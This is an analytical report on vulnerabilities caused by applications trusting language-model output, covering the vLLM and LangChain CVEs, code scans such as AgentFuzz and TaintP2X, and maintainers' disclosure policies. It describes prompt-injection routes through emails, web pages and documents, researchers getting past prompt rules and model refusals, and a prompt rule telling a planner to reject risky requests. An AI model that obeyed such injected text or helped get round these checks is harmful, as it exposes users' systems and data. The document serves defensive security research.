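Before the flaw reached users, an automated code reviewer warned about it on the GitHub page where a contributor proposed the parser, calling the use of `eval` on model output a critical security vulnerability. The released version still used `eval`. The people who approved the change may have missed the comment, disagreed with it or dealt with only part of the problem. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* dates the parser's addition to July 2025 and the disclosure and patch to 20 August.

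Red Hat rates CVE-2025-9141 as important instead of critical because an attacker needs a valid login. That makes sense if the attacker is the one logging in. But if an application logs in to vLLM and gives the model documents from strangers, a stranger might influence the tool call without an account.

A similar parser for a later Qwen format, vllm-mlx's *qwen3_xml_tool_parser*, avoids `eval`. According to its documentation, it takes types from the tool's definition and converts complex values with `ast.literal_eval`, which accepts numbers, text, lists and other plain values but does not run code such as function calls. The parser also adds missing closing tags if the model's reply ends too soon.

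Parsing can cause harm even if it executes nothing. OSV's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025) covers another vLLM tool-call parser, which searched replies with a very complex regular expression, a pattern for matching text. With some patterns, text that almost matches can make the computer try an enormous number of combinations before the match fails. An attacker could use this to slow the service severely. The flaw scored 6.5, and the only harm counted was to availability. The failure fits the fourth assumption, because the developers had a pattern for valid tool calls but did not limit the work that other text could cause.

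### Saved data that became objects again

Programs often save an object, such as a chat message with its date and settings, and rebuild it later. Turning the object into storable data is called serialization, and rebuilding it is called deserialization. The stored data has to include a marker showing what kind of object to build. If an attacker can add such a marker to ordinary data, the program may build an object that nobody intended.

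This happened in LangChain Core, the base package of LangChain. According to GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), which reproduces the project's December 2025 advisory, LangChain uses a reserved key to mark its own objects in stored data. The functions that saved data did not escape this key when it appeared in ordinary data, so the loading functions treated that data as a LangChain object. An attacker could use this to obtain secrets in the program's environment settings, such as passwords for other services.

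According to the advisory, the most common attack route is through fields in a model's response that hold information alongside the reply's text, and prompt injection can control these fields. Some LangChain functions serialize and deserialize the fields while a reply is arriving, so an application may deserialize them even if its developer never chose to.

However, the attack does not require a model. The advisory lists 12 ways of using LangChain that expose an application, and several involve untrusted documents or files that need not come from a model. The advisory's demonstration also passes prepared data to the functions without calling a model. The flaw is therefore not an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability under the strict definition, although the developers consider model output the most common route of attack.

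LangChain's developers had already limited the loader to classes from three of the project's own packages, so an attacker could not use it to create arbitrary objects. But some permitted classes could make network requests or change files as soon as the program created an object from them. The patch escapes the reserved key, shortens the default list of permitted classes and stops loading secrets from the environment by default.

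According to the advisory, "Trusting your own serialization output makes you vulnerable" if the saved data includes text from outside. The developers seem to have trusted their own saving function, expecting anything it produced to be safe to load even though it had copied other people's data into the result.

### What a schema does and does not guarantee

A schema specifies which fields data has and what type of value each field holds. Many model providers offer a structured-output mode, which is meant to make replies match the developer's schema. This deals with much of the fourth assumption, that output is well formed. Matching the schema does not make the content safe, though a developer might assume it does.

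Suppose the sums program requires a reply with a single text field, `formula`. Both the formula for the notebooks and an expression that opens a file fit this schema, so structured output does not reduce the danger if the program passes the field to a general-purpose evaluator. Langroid's LanceDocChatAgent had much the same design, with a field called `dataframe_calc`.

A schema protects only against the values it rules out. A field that accepts only numbers cannot contain a shell command, so the declared type of the port in create-mcp-server-stdio might have blocked the reported attack. A field that accepts only the names of products in the shop is also fairly safe. But a numeric field would accept 4,000 as well as 40, so the ordering program would still need a maximum quantity. Code also has to enforce the schema, because the model may not follow it.

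In vLLM, the parser would not have called `eval` if the tool definition had been complete, so a schema would have prevented that harm. The tool would still have had to check any text it received. In LangChain Core, checking only the data's form could not have helped, because the harmful data was well formed, which is why the loader recognised it.

A schema doesn't make output safe to display unless the program also decides how to show each field. For example, a chart's title field might accept any text, including markup, so the program has to escape or sanitize the title even if the rest of the chart contains only numbers.

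These records show gaps that a schema would leave open, but none includes a statement from a developer who relied on a schema for safety. It is unknown how common the belief is that a schema makes output safe.

### Why the counts contain so few of these flaws

Only a small minority of the display flaws in the studies involve a model. Shen and colleagues found 3 flaws involving model-written scripts and 25 in which a browser ran a malicious script without a model's involvement. Wang and colleagues found 3 cases of cross-site scripting that worked through model output and 31 ordinary cases. These proportions may be roughly right, since many pages in a web interface never display a model's reply, but they also depend on whether the person who described each flaw mentioned the model.

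Some descriptions of Open WebUI's flaws do not show whether a user or a model wrote the harmful text. KoreLogic's 2024 advisory begins with a prompt that makes the model produce a script. However, Vulners' *CVE-2025-46719* refers only to HTML tags in "chat messages", and the 2026 record for the formula flaw refers to a "chat message". Users and models can both write chat messages, so these two descriptions alone do not identify the source. Such vague wording lowers Ma and colleagues' count, because they left out cases with weak evidence.

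The weakness labels don't provide the missing information.

| Record | Source of the harmful text, according to the description | Weakness label |
|---|---|---|
| LoLLMs WebUI, CVE-2024-1602 | Model output, with user input also affected | Cross-site scripting |
| Open WebUI, CVE-2024-6706 | A model that follows a malicious prompt | Cross-site scripting |
| Lobe Chat, CVE-2025-59417 | Chat messages that web pages, MCP servers or tools can influence | Cross-site scripting |
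| AnythingLLM, CVE-2026-41318 | Text that the model writes around a tool call | Cross-site scripting, faulty escaping and template injection |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-9141 | Arguments that the model passes to a tool | Unsafe deserialization |
| LangChain Core, CVE-2025-68664 | User-controlled data, most often fields in a model's response | Unsafe deserialization |

AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, partly makes up for this. Its entry for the LoLLMs flaw repeats the CVE description and adds a reason for including the flaw.

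The vLLM advisory first appeared in August 2025, but OSV also lists the flaw under an identifier from July 2026, so a careless count by year could include it twice.

Some fixes may never reach the vulnerability databases. According to KoreLogic, Open WebUI's maintainer closed its researchers' report in May 2024 without replying to them, and the project later seems to have fixed the flaw without an announcement. The details are public because KoreLogic published them that August. In February 2026, the developers of Helicone, a tool for monitoring LLM applications, accepted a change that removes dangerous HTML from model output (ink-the-squid, 2026, *security*). Helicone's existing protection had covered only links and images. The change's title mentions LLM outputs, so it is easy to find in the project's code history, but it will appear in vulnerability databases only if someone also filed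 a record.

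## What scans of source code find beyond the records

Some research teams have scanned source code directly and found many flaws that the vulnerability databases lacked. One scan also gives a rough idea of how often developers check a model's output, which vulnerability records cannot show.

### What a scan counts

These studies count places where model output can reach a sink without an adequate check. In the sums program, a scan would start at the line that calls the model and follow the reply through the parser to the evaluator, a route called a path. If the evaluator accepts only arithmetic, the path is harmless and a good scan should discard it.

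Some tools only read the code, so they can cover thousands of projects, but they may report a path that the running program would never take. They also need a list of the function calls that return a model's reply, because Xu and colleagues found that standard scanners lose track of data at those calls. Other tools run the program, send it requests and check whether outside text reaches the sink. Their findings are more certain, but they take longer to test each program and miss any code that their requests don't reach.

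After a scan reports a path, the researchers may show that it can do harm, a maintainer may confirm and fix it, and the path may get a CVE. The studies count paths at different stages of this process, so their totals are not directly comparable.

### The first scans

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, October 2024) describes a scan of the source code of 11 frameworks with LLMSmith, a tool that looks for remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs code on someone else's computer. LLMSmith reported 51 chains of function calls leading from a function meant for application developers to one that runs code, with a false-positive rate of 13.7%. The team found 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed code execution. Developers confirmed 17, and 13 received CVEs.

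The team also collected 51 applications that these flaws might affect and successfully attacked 17 of them. The team had picked applications that used a vulnerable function or resembled those that did, so the result doesn't show what share of all applications were vulnerable. The other 34 may not have checked the model's output, since an attack can also fail because the model's replies vary or because the program runs in isolation.

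*Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues) examines database queries written by language models. They hired a red team, security testers who act as attackers, which found vulnerabilities in all five real applications it tested. The researchers' automated tool found only 48% of the red team's attacks. The researchers reported the flaws and were still waiting for the developers' feedback when they wrote the paper.

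They also built a job-listing site to test whether rules in the prompt could prevent harmful database queries. With LangChain's standard prompt, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote any query the user asked for. The researchers then added rules against changing data or reading other people's details. These stopped some attacks, but the researchers found a way around each rule that worked in all 20 trials. The site's database account could run any statement, so the prompt and the model were the only safeguards. Models newer than GPT-3.5 may follow such rules more reliably.

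AgentFuzz, a tool from a different team, runs the program it tests. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried it on 20 popular open-source agents that people can use through a website. The agents' code contained 828 calls to potentially dangerous functions. AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents, and the team confirmed all 34 by hand. The flaws had received 23 CVEs by the time of publication, according to the paper's figures for individual agents, although one passage gives 27.

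AgentFuzz also ran LLMSmith on the same 20 agents. LLMSmith reported 342 flaws, but only 10 were real, so 97% were false alarms. Some came from calls that no user could influence, and others from checks that LLMSmith did not recognise. LLMSmith had done much better on the 11 frameworks, though the two studies may have defined false alarms differently. A count of unchecked alerts from a source code scan can therefore be far too high.

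### How often developers had a sufficient check

The calls that AgentFuzz did not flag are the most useful ones in the study for the question of trust. The team picked 83 of them at random and read the code. In 78, no user could get harmful text into the call through a prompt. Another four had strict checks, such as one that let only certain numeric values reach an evaluator. AgentFuzz missed a flaw in the last one because the program stored the harmful text and used it only when the user sent another message.

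These figures can be used to estimate roughly how often developers included a sufficient check. If each of the 34 flaws corresponds to one call, AgentFuzz left 794 calls unflagged. Scaling up the sample gives about 38 calls with a sufficient check and about 10 missed flaws. Adding the missed flaws to the 34 that AgentFuzz found gives about 44 calls without a sufficient check. Developers of these agents may therefore have protected nearly half of the dangerous calls that a user could influence.

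This estimate depends on only four protected calls, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to two-thirds. It also covers only popular agents. Still, it compares protected calls with unprotected ones, whereas a vulnerability database rarely records checks that worked.

### What 75 repositories out of 4,772 means

In *TaintP2X*, an April 2026 paper, He, Wang and colleagues covered far more projects by only reading code. They collected 41,266 GitHub repositories that both called a model and contained a potentially dangerous function, then kept the 4,772 with at least 50 stars. Their tool, also called TaintP2X, found 101 paths from model output to such a function, in 75 of these repositories. Of these paths, 74 led to functions that run code or commands, 15 to files, 9 to network requests, 2 to email and 1 to a database.

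The team submitted 40 findings to developers, who confirmed 7 and had fixed 5 by publication. It didn't submit others, mainly because an advisory or the project's documentation already covered the problem, the possible harm was small, or the code was only a test or demonstration.

The 75 repositories are about 1.6% of the 4,772. In many of the 4,772, the developers had nothing to check, so this percentage doesn't measure how many developers carelessly trust a model. Each of the 4,772 contains a model call and a dangerous function, but the two may be unconnected. TaintP2X counts Python's ordinary function for opening files as a possible sink, and many programs open files. The sums program, for example, might open a settings file when it starts, without ever letting the model choose a file name.

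A better comparison would include only repositories in which model output reaches a sink, with or without a check. He and colleagues do not report how many there are, but an earlier stage of their analysis suggests a range for the share without adequate checks. TaintP2X first flagged 263 repositories, then discarded 188 as less convincing. If model output reached a sink in all 263, and the discarded 188 had adequate checks, then 29% lacked them. If model output reached a sink in none of the 188, the share would be 100%. The false alarms that He and colleagues describe include both functions that only looked like model calls and checks that the tool overlooked, so the share for the flagged repositories is probably somewhere in between.

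The figure of 75 is uncertain too. TaintP2X detected 27 of 35 known flaws, or 77%. If it detected the same share of unknown flaws, the true number of affected repositories would be about 97, or 2.0%. But 14 of the 35 known flaws are listed under LangChain, and the tool may do worse on less familiar code. TaintP2X also supports only Python, and the minimum of 50 stars excluded almost 90% of the repositories the team had collected.

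Some of the 75 may not be problems in practice. TaintP2X treats any value passed into a function as something a user might control, so it could count a script that one person runs on a laptop, even though that person can already run any code there. Developers confirmed only 7 findings, but the other 33 weren't necessarily wrong, since maintainers may not have replied.

The 1.6% is therefore the share of moderately popular projects in which one tool found an apparently unprotected path. It is a poor estimate of how many developers trust model output, because most of the projects may never have required their developers to decide whether to trust it.

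### MCP servers and coding agents

The largest scan, reported in *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), covered 39,884 MCP server repositories. The tool searched the code for possible flaws, then had an agent call the server and checked whether an attack had a visible effect. It found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVEs by publication.

That is fewer than three flaws per 1,000 repositories, partly because the scan looked only for unsafe commands, file paths and network requests. It also excluded tools whose purpose is to run commands, so the 106 flaws are better evidence of mistakes than the paths in the TaintP2X study, where a program may be meant to run the model's code.

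In a separate test, VIPER-MCP detected flaws in 120 of 130 vulnerable servers and raised no false alarms on 130 servers that experts considered safe. But only 63 of the vulnerable servers came from earlier CVEs. The other 67 may have come from the team's own scan, which also produced 67 CVEs. If so, the tool had an advantage on them, and its success rate on flaws reported by others would be nearer 84% than the overall 92%.

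Sun and colleagues also noticed that models often cleaned up suspicious arguments before sending them to a server, for example by escaping special characters. This could hide a missing check from developers who test a server only through a model, because they may see only harmless arguments for as long as the model keeps correcting them. One server expected a number but accepted any text and used it to build a file path. In ordinary use, the model supplied a number.

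Lv and colleagues used AgentLens to trigger 44 flaws, all in coding agents. The tool started with 70 candidate paths, so nearly two-thirds were exploitable. Twelve of the flaws have received CVEs, but not all twelve involve trust in model output. One is a login code sent without encryption, which an attacker can exploit without any text from a model. In others, a project's documentation or coding guidelines lead the agent to write unsafe code. The harm may then come later, when someone runs the finished project, and a code review might serve as the check.

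### Which sinks the scans find

The table compares three sets of flaws by where the model's output went. The first column has the 24 records that Wang and colleagues attributed to unvalidated output. The second has the 35 known flaws that the TaintP2X study used to test its tool, and the third has the 101 paths the tool found in the large scan.

| Where the output went | 24 records | 35 known flaws | 101 paths from the scan |
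|---|---|---|---|
| Code or commands | 11 (46%) | 22 (63%) | 74 (73%) |
| Database queries | 5 (21%) | 7 (20%) | 1 (1%) |
| Files | 4 (17%) | 4 (11%) | 15 (15%) |
| Network requests | 1 (4%) | 2 (6%) | 9 (9%) |
| Email | None | None | 2 (2%) |
| Web pages | 3 (13%) | None | Not searched |

Code and commands are the largest group in all three. TaintP2X looked for several kinds of sink in every repository, so its scan makes it less likely that code and commands make up a large share of the records only because researchers looked for such flaws first. However, the scan counts paths, so a project that runs generated code in several places can count more than once. Fifty of the 74 paths lead to Python's `exec` or `eval`, and some of these programs may be meant to run whatever Python the model writes.

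Database queries make up about a fifth of the known flaws but only 1% of the paths. TaintP2X detected 4 of the 7 known database flaws and 18 of the 22 that involve code, a difference too small to explain the drop. The only database path it found used a particular Python library for SQLite, so the tool may not recognise many of the other ways programs send queries. Model-written queries may also be less common in ordinary applications than in the frameworks that dominate the records. The low figure doesn't mean that developers check queries more carefully, especially as the red team succeeded against all five applications in the prompt-to-SQL study.

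The scan provides no evidence about web pages, because TaintP2X doesn't check for model output that a browser displays. Chat interfaces with the display flaws found in the records could have passed the scan.

### How many findings became CVEs

Another study, *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, used a tool called AgentDoS to look for denial-of-service flaws in 20 popular agents. These flaws let a request make an agent use so much memory, computing time or other resources that it stops working properly. The tool found 36 of them in 16 of the agents.

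| Tool | What it examined | New flaws | CVEs by publication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 11 frameworks | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| AgentFuzz | 20 agents | 34 | 23 | 68% |
| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 MCP server repositories | 106 | 67 | 63% |
| AgentDoS | 20 agents | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| AgentLens | 5 coding agents | 44 | 12 | 27% |

Between about a third and three-quarters of these flaws had no CVE when the papers appeared, even though researchers had already found and demonstrated them. Some CVEs were probably assigned later, particularly for AgentLens, because Lv and colleagues mention flaws that were still undisclosed. TaintP2X is missing from the table because its paper reports confirmations and fixes but no CVE total.

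Flaws that people outside academic teams find may be less likely to reach the catalogue. Academic teams have a reason to pursue CVEs, which help show that a new tool works, but a user who notices a problem may just open an issue on GitHub. Shi and colleagues collected 35 MCP server flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database and another 18 from GitHub issues. They searched the database for any open-source MCP server but checked the issues of only 100 popular ones, so a wider search of issues would probably have found more flaws without a record.

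The scans also add records to the databases. AgentFuzz produced 23 CVEs from only 20 agents, more than half as many as the 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws that Ma and colleagues found. The MCP scan produced 67 CVEs, nearly three times the 24 MCP flaws that He, Patel and Wang found in the CVE database up to February 2026. A sudden rise in records could therefore mean that a research team has released a new tool, rather than that developers have become more careless.

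Nobody knows how many flaws remain. AgentFuzz may have missed some in the 20 agents, even though its 34 included all 10 that LLMSmith found there. When Lv and colleagues later compared tools on Langflow, a program for building agents, AgentLens found 11 flaws and AgentFuzz found 3, partly because AgentLens looks for a wider range of flaws. A third tool, which only read the code, found none that the researchers could validate. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how many flaws their own tool missed in the five coding agents.

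### Whether the cause is "over-trust"

He et al. attribute the flaws they studied to developers' "over-trust" in model output. The AgentFuzz paper similarly blames "over-reliance". Neither paper reports asking developers what they believed, which a path through the code cannot show by itself.

The two programs that He and colleagues describe in most detail do not fit the explanation well, because both had checks. One filtered model-written code for forbidden names before running it, and the other tried to keep the model's file edits inside a workspace folder. The developers had evidently realised that the output could do harm, but they trusted their inadequate checks too much, as Langroid's developers did with their filter.

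Many of the 34 flaws in the AgentFuzz study had some protection. For 14, the researchers had to get around instructions in the prompt or the model's own refusals, and for 5 they had to escape a restricted environment for running code. Some flaws may belong to both groups, so between 15 and 20 had neither protection. These are the most likely cases of simple over-trust, although their developers might equally have overlooked the danger.

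The AgentFuzz paper contains one direct piece of evidence about what developers believed. The prompt for TaskWeaver, an agent maintained by Microsoft, includes the instruction that the "Planner must reject the User's request if it contains potential security risks". Whoever wrote this foresaw harmful requests and counted on the model to refuse them. Liu and colleagues observe that agent developers tend to use prompts this way even where a check in code would be suitable. "Over-trust" seems a fair description of that practice if the prompt is the main safeguard, and the practice matches the fifth assumption, that a prompt, training or a filter will keep the output safe.

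None of these studies compares how the same program handles model output and ordinary user input, so they can't show that developers trust models more than other sources. A developer who checks what people type into a form but runs the model's reply unchecked seems to trust the model more than the user, whereas checking neither points to a more general lack of care.

He and colleagues also write that a significant portion of developers had no security measures, but don't give a number. Some of those developers may have known about the danger. The findings the team chose not to submit included problems that the projects' own advisories or documentation already described, so a scan can count a path as a sign of over-trust even though the developer has publicly warned about it.

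## What developers said when the flaws were reported

When someone reports a flaw, the developer sometimes explains why a check was missing. These explanations are the closest thing in the public record to evidence of what developers believed. In the best-documented cases, the developers already knew that model output could be dangerous, and they disagreed with the reporter mainly about who should deal with it.

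### How often developers acted

Shen and colleagues sorted developers' reactions to the 221 agent flaws in their study into four groups.

| Reaction | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the report or disputed that there was a vulnerability | 52 | 23.5% |
| Acknowledged a risk but took no action | 10 | 4.5% |
| Took more than 60 days to mitigate the flaw | 26 | 11.8% |
| Mitigated the flaw within 60 days | 133 | 60.2% |

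Mitigation can mean as little as adding a warning, so not all of the 159 flaws in the last two groups were repaired. The researchers chose the 60-day line themselves because no accepted standard exists. They treat a faster response as a sign of higher priority, but a slow response may also mean that the flaw was hard to fix. The median time was 11 days, and developers dealt with three-quarters of the 159 flaws within 50 days. A 30-day line would therefore have put between 80 and 119 flaws in the fastest group.

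The first group combines developers who disputed a report, and so had presumably thought about it, with developers who never replied and may not have read it. Shen and colleagues attribute all 62 unmitigated flaws to "various developer concerns", but the developers who never replied expressed no concern.

The paper does not fully break down developers' reactions to flaws that involve model output. It does report that most of the ten flaws developers acknowledged but did not mitigate involve model output used as a tool's arguments. Such flaws make up about a quarter of the 221, so a random group of ten would contain only two or three. Ten is a small sample, but the difference suggests that developers found these flaws harder to fix or were less willing to try.

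### Why some developers left the code alone

To find out why, Shen and colleagues collected the developers' comments. One Langflow developer was responding to a report that a component could run Python code from a model (CVE-2024-42835). The developer thought a security update to the component wasn't worth making, because there are too many ways to escape even a sandbox, and said that Langflow's administrators should know about the risk and not let clients run code.

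This developer clearly did not expect the code to be harmless. But the argument against a sandbox is weak, because a sandbox that a skilled attacker can escape may still stop less skilled attackers and contain accidents. Restricting who can use the component is more sensible advice, but it doesn't help if a trusted employee gives the agent a document with hidden instructions.

A LlamaIndex developer gave a similar answer about the text-to-SQL feature: "There will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL." The developer added that people who build applications with the feature have to understand the risks and use it safely. Someone will probably always find a way to make a model write a harmful query, but the harm also depends on what the database allows. LlamaIndex could not set up a read-only account in its users' databases, but it could have rejected everything except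 `SELECT` by default, as Langroid later did.

MetaGPT's developers called a report about code execution reasonable "in a certain sense", but said there is always a tradeoff between security and functionality. MetaGPT runs the software it generates because it needs to test it, but that doesn't explain why it would do so without isolation.

LangChain's developers gave another kind of reason when they announced their package for experimental code. They wrote that people loved how fast the community added new ideas and papers, and that contributors could now share such ideas without anyone mistaking them for production-ready code. Shen and colleagues describe the move as a compromise between security and functionality, but the passage they quote is more about speed. It suggests that some of LangChain's unchecked code began as a quick version of a research idea, written by someone who may not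 have thought about attackers.

None of these developers argued that the model's provider should have prevented the harmful output. TaskWeaver's developers did rely on the model for protection by instructing it in the prompt to reject risky requests, but they wrote that instruction before anyone reported the flaw.

Developers seldom say publicly that they overlooked a risk. The clearest case is Microsoft's explanation that a developer had accidentally made Semantic Kernel's download helper available to the model. A Langflow flaw from 2026 also looks like an oversight. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33873* describes an assistant that ran model-written Python during a step apparently meant to validate it. Langflow fixed the flaw in version 1.9.0. The advisory, in GCVE's *GHSA-V8HW-MH8C-JXFC*, recommends treating all model output as untrusted and running generated code only with explicit approval, in a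 hardened sandbox. This is close to the opposite of the Langflow developer's comment from 2024. However, a researcher at Tencent found the flaw and may have written the recommendations, so the advisory doesn't show that Langflow's developers had changed their minds.

The comments overrepresent developers who objected to a report, because Shen and colleagues looked for explanations of why flaws remained unfixed. A developer who agrees with a report can fix the code and close the thread without explaining anything. Many of the 133 quick responses may have come from developers who had never considered the danger.

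### Records that the supplier disputes

A flaw can stay in the catalogue even when its supplier disputes it. NVD's *CVE-2025-46059 Detail* (2025) describes indirect prompt injection through LangChain's GmailToolkit, which connects agents to email. A malicious email could make an application run an attacker's code. LangChain disputes the record, arguing that the code execution came from user-written code that did not follow LangChain's security practices. The entry notes the dispute and has no severity score from NVD.

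Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46059* describes the same problem as a vulnerability in LangChain and gives no suitable mitigation. But if LangChain's account is correct, an application's developer can mitigate the problem by isolating the code or no longer running it.

On that account, LangChain's toolkit fetched the email, but someone else's program contained the sink. This supports LangChain's position, since developers can fix a sink more reliably than they can prevent prompt injection. Still, a developer who connects an agent to an inbox might not realise that anyone who emails it can influence what the agent does.

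The databases also differ on LlamaIndex's text-to-SQL feature. Snyk has revoked its advisory, but OSV's *CVE-2024-23751* (2024) still rates the flaw 9.8 (critical) and gives the example of an attacker deleting a school's student records. Whether a company is warned about the flaw would therefore depend on which database it checks.

### Which reports projects accept

A project's security policy sets out which problems the project regards as its own, and is more carefully thought out than a comment in an issue thread, which may be only one maintainer's opinion.

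In 2024, LangChain's *Updated security policy* excluded tools from its bounty programme on the grounds that tools interact with the real world and developers "are responsible for the security of their tools". LlamaIndex's *Security Policy*, in a copy archived in March 2025, has almost the same sentence about tools contributed by its community. Both projects ran their bounties through huntr, and probably one copied the other or both used a common text, so the policies are weak evidence that the two teams reached the same view independently.

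Before LangChain rewrote its policy in 2026, it referred researchers to its advice on good practice to learn what it considered a vulnerability and what it considered the developer's responsibility. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, updated in February, instead bases the severity of open-source flaws on "realistic impact in common deployments". The programme through which LangChain now takes reports about its open-source projects has a more explicit rule that prompt injection and unsafe model output are not vulnerabilities on their own.

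The policy of OpenClaw, the agent framework with hundreds of advisories, at one point excluded all prompt injection attacks. A version that seems to be later excludes them unless they also get past one of the program's security boundaries.

| Policy | Reports about prompt injection or model output | Other exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain, 2024 | No specific rule | Tools, experimental code and, in most cases, code with a security notice |
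| LangChain, February 2026 | Prompt injection usually out of scope without "demonstrated exploitability" | Problems that affect only LangChain's users and involve no flaw under its control |
| LangChain, current reporting programme | Out of scope unless prompt injection exploits a flaw in the framework's own code | Developers' own code and non-default configurations |
| LlamaIndex, archived March 2025 | No specific rule | Community tools, experimental code and, in most cases, code with a security notice |
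| OpenClaw, apparently earlier | Prompt injection out of scope | Exposure to the public internet and uses that the documentation advises against |
| OpenClaw, apparently later | Out of scope unless the attack bypasses a policy, authentication or sandbox boundary | The same, plus servers shared by people who do not trust one another |

The latest LangChain and OpenClaw rules do not count manipulation of the model as a vulnerability, though a failure in a barrier around the model can count. This is reasonable if nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, but whether a report is valid then depends on which barriers the project provides. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, which its developers consider normal for a program with one trusted operator. With it off, there is no sandbox to bypass, so an attack in which a malicious web page gets the agent to run a command might not qualify as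 exploiting a vulnerability, even though it comes from the page's author and not the trusted operator.

LangChain's current rule would probably cover the original flaw in LLMMathChain, because LangChain's own code ran the model's reply by default. It would probably not cover the dataframe agent, which runs generated code only after a developer sets `allow_dangerous_code`.

Despite the narrower scope, LangChain does not consider model output safe. Its current *Security policy* tells developers to assume that a model may use its access in any way its permissions allow. For example, if the model's database account can delete data, they should expect the model to delete some. The policy adds that further training and good design can make mistakes less likely but cannot eliminate them.

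In *docs*, Kennedy (2026) proposed adding threat models to LangChain's code repository. Threat models describe what could go wrong and who should prevent it. One labels model output "untrusted" where parsers and tools receive it. Another notes that LangChain's shell tool passes the model's commands to the shell without validating them. This is by design, and separate execution policies provide the isolation. A developer can therefore regard output as untrusted and still write code that acts on it without checking it, expecting something else to limit the damage. AI agents generated the threat models, so the wording may not be the developers' own, although Kennedy submitted it under his name and wrote that source code analysis had validated the findings.

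huntr's *run-llama / llama_index* lists the outcomes of bounty reports about LlamaIndex, which show how reviewers apply policy. Four reports with "prompt" in the title earned $750 or $1,500 each, the last in February 2025. Three later ones earned nothing, two because reviewers considered them merely "informative" and one because it was a duplicate.

Reviewers seem to have become stricter in general, rather than deciding to stop accepting flaws that involve a model. More than 20 reports dated 22 June 2025 have the same "informative" status, and most of them concern ordinary problems such as path traversal. Reporters wrote the titles themselves, so a report may involve a model even if its title doesn't mention a prompt.

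LangChain has accepted 25 of the 190 submissions to its current reporting programme, or 13%. The other 165 include reports still awaiting a decision, and LangChain excludes reports for many reasons unrelated to models. The programme has paid out $13,250, according to its statistics, but it no longer offers bounties, so fewer researchers may now look for flaws in LangChain.

### What developers think when nobody has filed a report

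The comments and policies come from a few well-known projects that have had to respond to security researchers. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) takes a wider view and reports that developers often leave security to the model, through ambiguous prompts, or to users who cannot fully assess the risks. Leaving security to the model matches the fifth trust assumption. But security testers drew this conclusion about developers, and a developer who writes a vague safety instruction may have other protections in mind.

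Interviews and surveys can reach developers who have never received a security report. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), for example, is about how developers perceive, prioritize and address risks in agentic products. A general question about risk would not establish whether developers trust model output, since someone may worry a lot about wrong answers and never think about code execution. Researchers would need to ask developers whether they consider the output untrusted and what they check before it reaches a sink, then compare the answers with their code, because LangChain's shell tool shows that the two can differ.

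### Who should make the program safe

Framework developers have good reason to leave some decisions to others, because they do not know where their code will run. LangChain recommends limiting an agent to one directory, giving it read-only keys and restricting its database account to the tables it needs, which only the person deploying the application can do properly. MetaGPT's developers pointed out that stricter built-in limits could also break legitimate uses. Shen and colleagues add that a service with millions of users cannot realistically create a new container for every session.

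Langflow's documentation states this division of work explicitly. It warns administrators that the program does not isolate users from one another within a single process or restrict access to the local disk and network, and that they are responsible for isolating the infrastructure and running workflows safely.

Many people will install a program without reading such a warning, so its safety will depend on its default settings. According to the 2026 advisory about Langflow's assistant, the default settings, which included automatic login, could expose the flaw to more people. An administrator who kept the defaults could therefore have had automatic login and no isolation.

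Rapid7's *CVE-2026-27966* describes a flaw in Langflow, whose developers set LangChain's `allow_dangerous_code` option to true in a component for analysing data files. They were writing software for other people to deploy, so they knew no more than LangChain's developers about the servers it would run on. Each server's administrator was best placed to decide whether to allow dangerous code, but Langflow gave them no option to set. An attacker could use prompt injection to run commands on the server. Langflow fixed the flaw in version 1.8.0.

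Users also probably do not know enough about the risks they take on to meaningfully accept them. Kennedy's draft stated that users who choose a particular template format accept the remaining risk that an attacker will escape its sandbox. Another LangChain contributor objected that the sandbox was not very secure and that most users were apparently unaware of this.

Security specialists may underestimate this problem because the danger is obvious to them. The firm Include Security, which reviewed the application Consumer Reports was building, ranks components that turn a user's question into code or SQL first among those that experts consider hard to secure. Consumer Reports learned this from a professional review, which a small team might be unable to afford.

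Safe defaults would answer much of the objection while leaving the decision to people who understand their deployment. A framework could isolate generated code unless someone turns the isolation off, and accept only `SELECT` statements unless someone allows more. This would mean extra work for the framework's developers, and the program might do less when people first try it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* recommends that researchers supply ready-made, hardened sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call, without having to become experts in prompt injection. Shen and colleagues want governments and industry groups to define what security means for each common use of agents, which would give maintainers and reporters a shared standard for deciding whether a behaviour is a flaw.

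## What the fixes changed and whether they held

Fixes for unsafe model output do one of three things. Some stop the program from depending on the output being safe. Some let the program use the output as before but limit the harm the output can do. Others shift responsibility, usually to whoever installs the program or builds on it. Records seldom show which kind of fix a developer made, so a database may list a flaw as fixed when the developer has only added a warning.

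### Six strategies

Developers had mitigated 159 of the agent flaws, and Shen and colleagues sorted the fixes into six strategies. Developers sometimes combined strategies, so the counts add up to 179. The last column of the table is an interpretation and does not come from the study.

| Strategy | What developers did | Flaws | Share of 159 | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | Added rules that filter out unsafe content | 93 | 58% | Withdraws some trust |
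| Secure replacement | Rewrote the risky code in a safer way | 34 | 21% | Usually withdraws trust |
| Security notice | Warned users in the code, the documentation or the running program | 25 | 16% | Shifts responsibility |
| Removal | Deleted the risky feature | 13 | 8% | Withdraws trust completely |
| Experimental package | Moved the code to a package whose security they disclaim | 12 | 8% | Shifts responsibility |
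| Isolation | Ran the risky code in a container or similar environment | 2 | 1% | Limits the damage |

These figures cover all kinds of flaws in agents, including ordinary ones such as path traversal, so they do not show how often developers sanitize model output.

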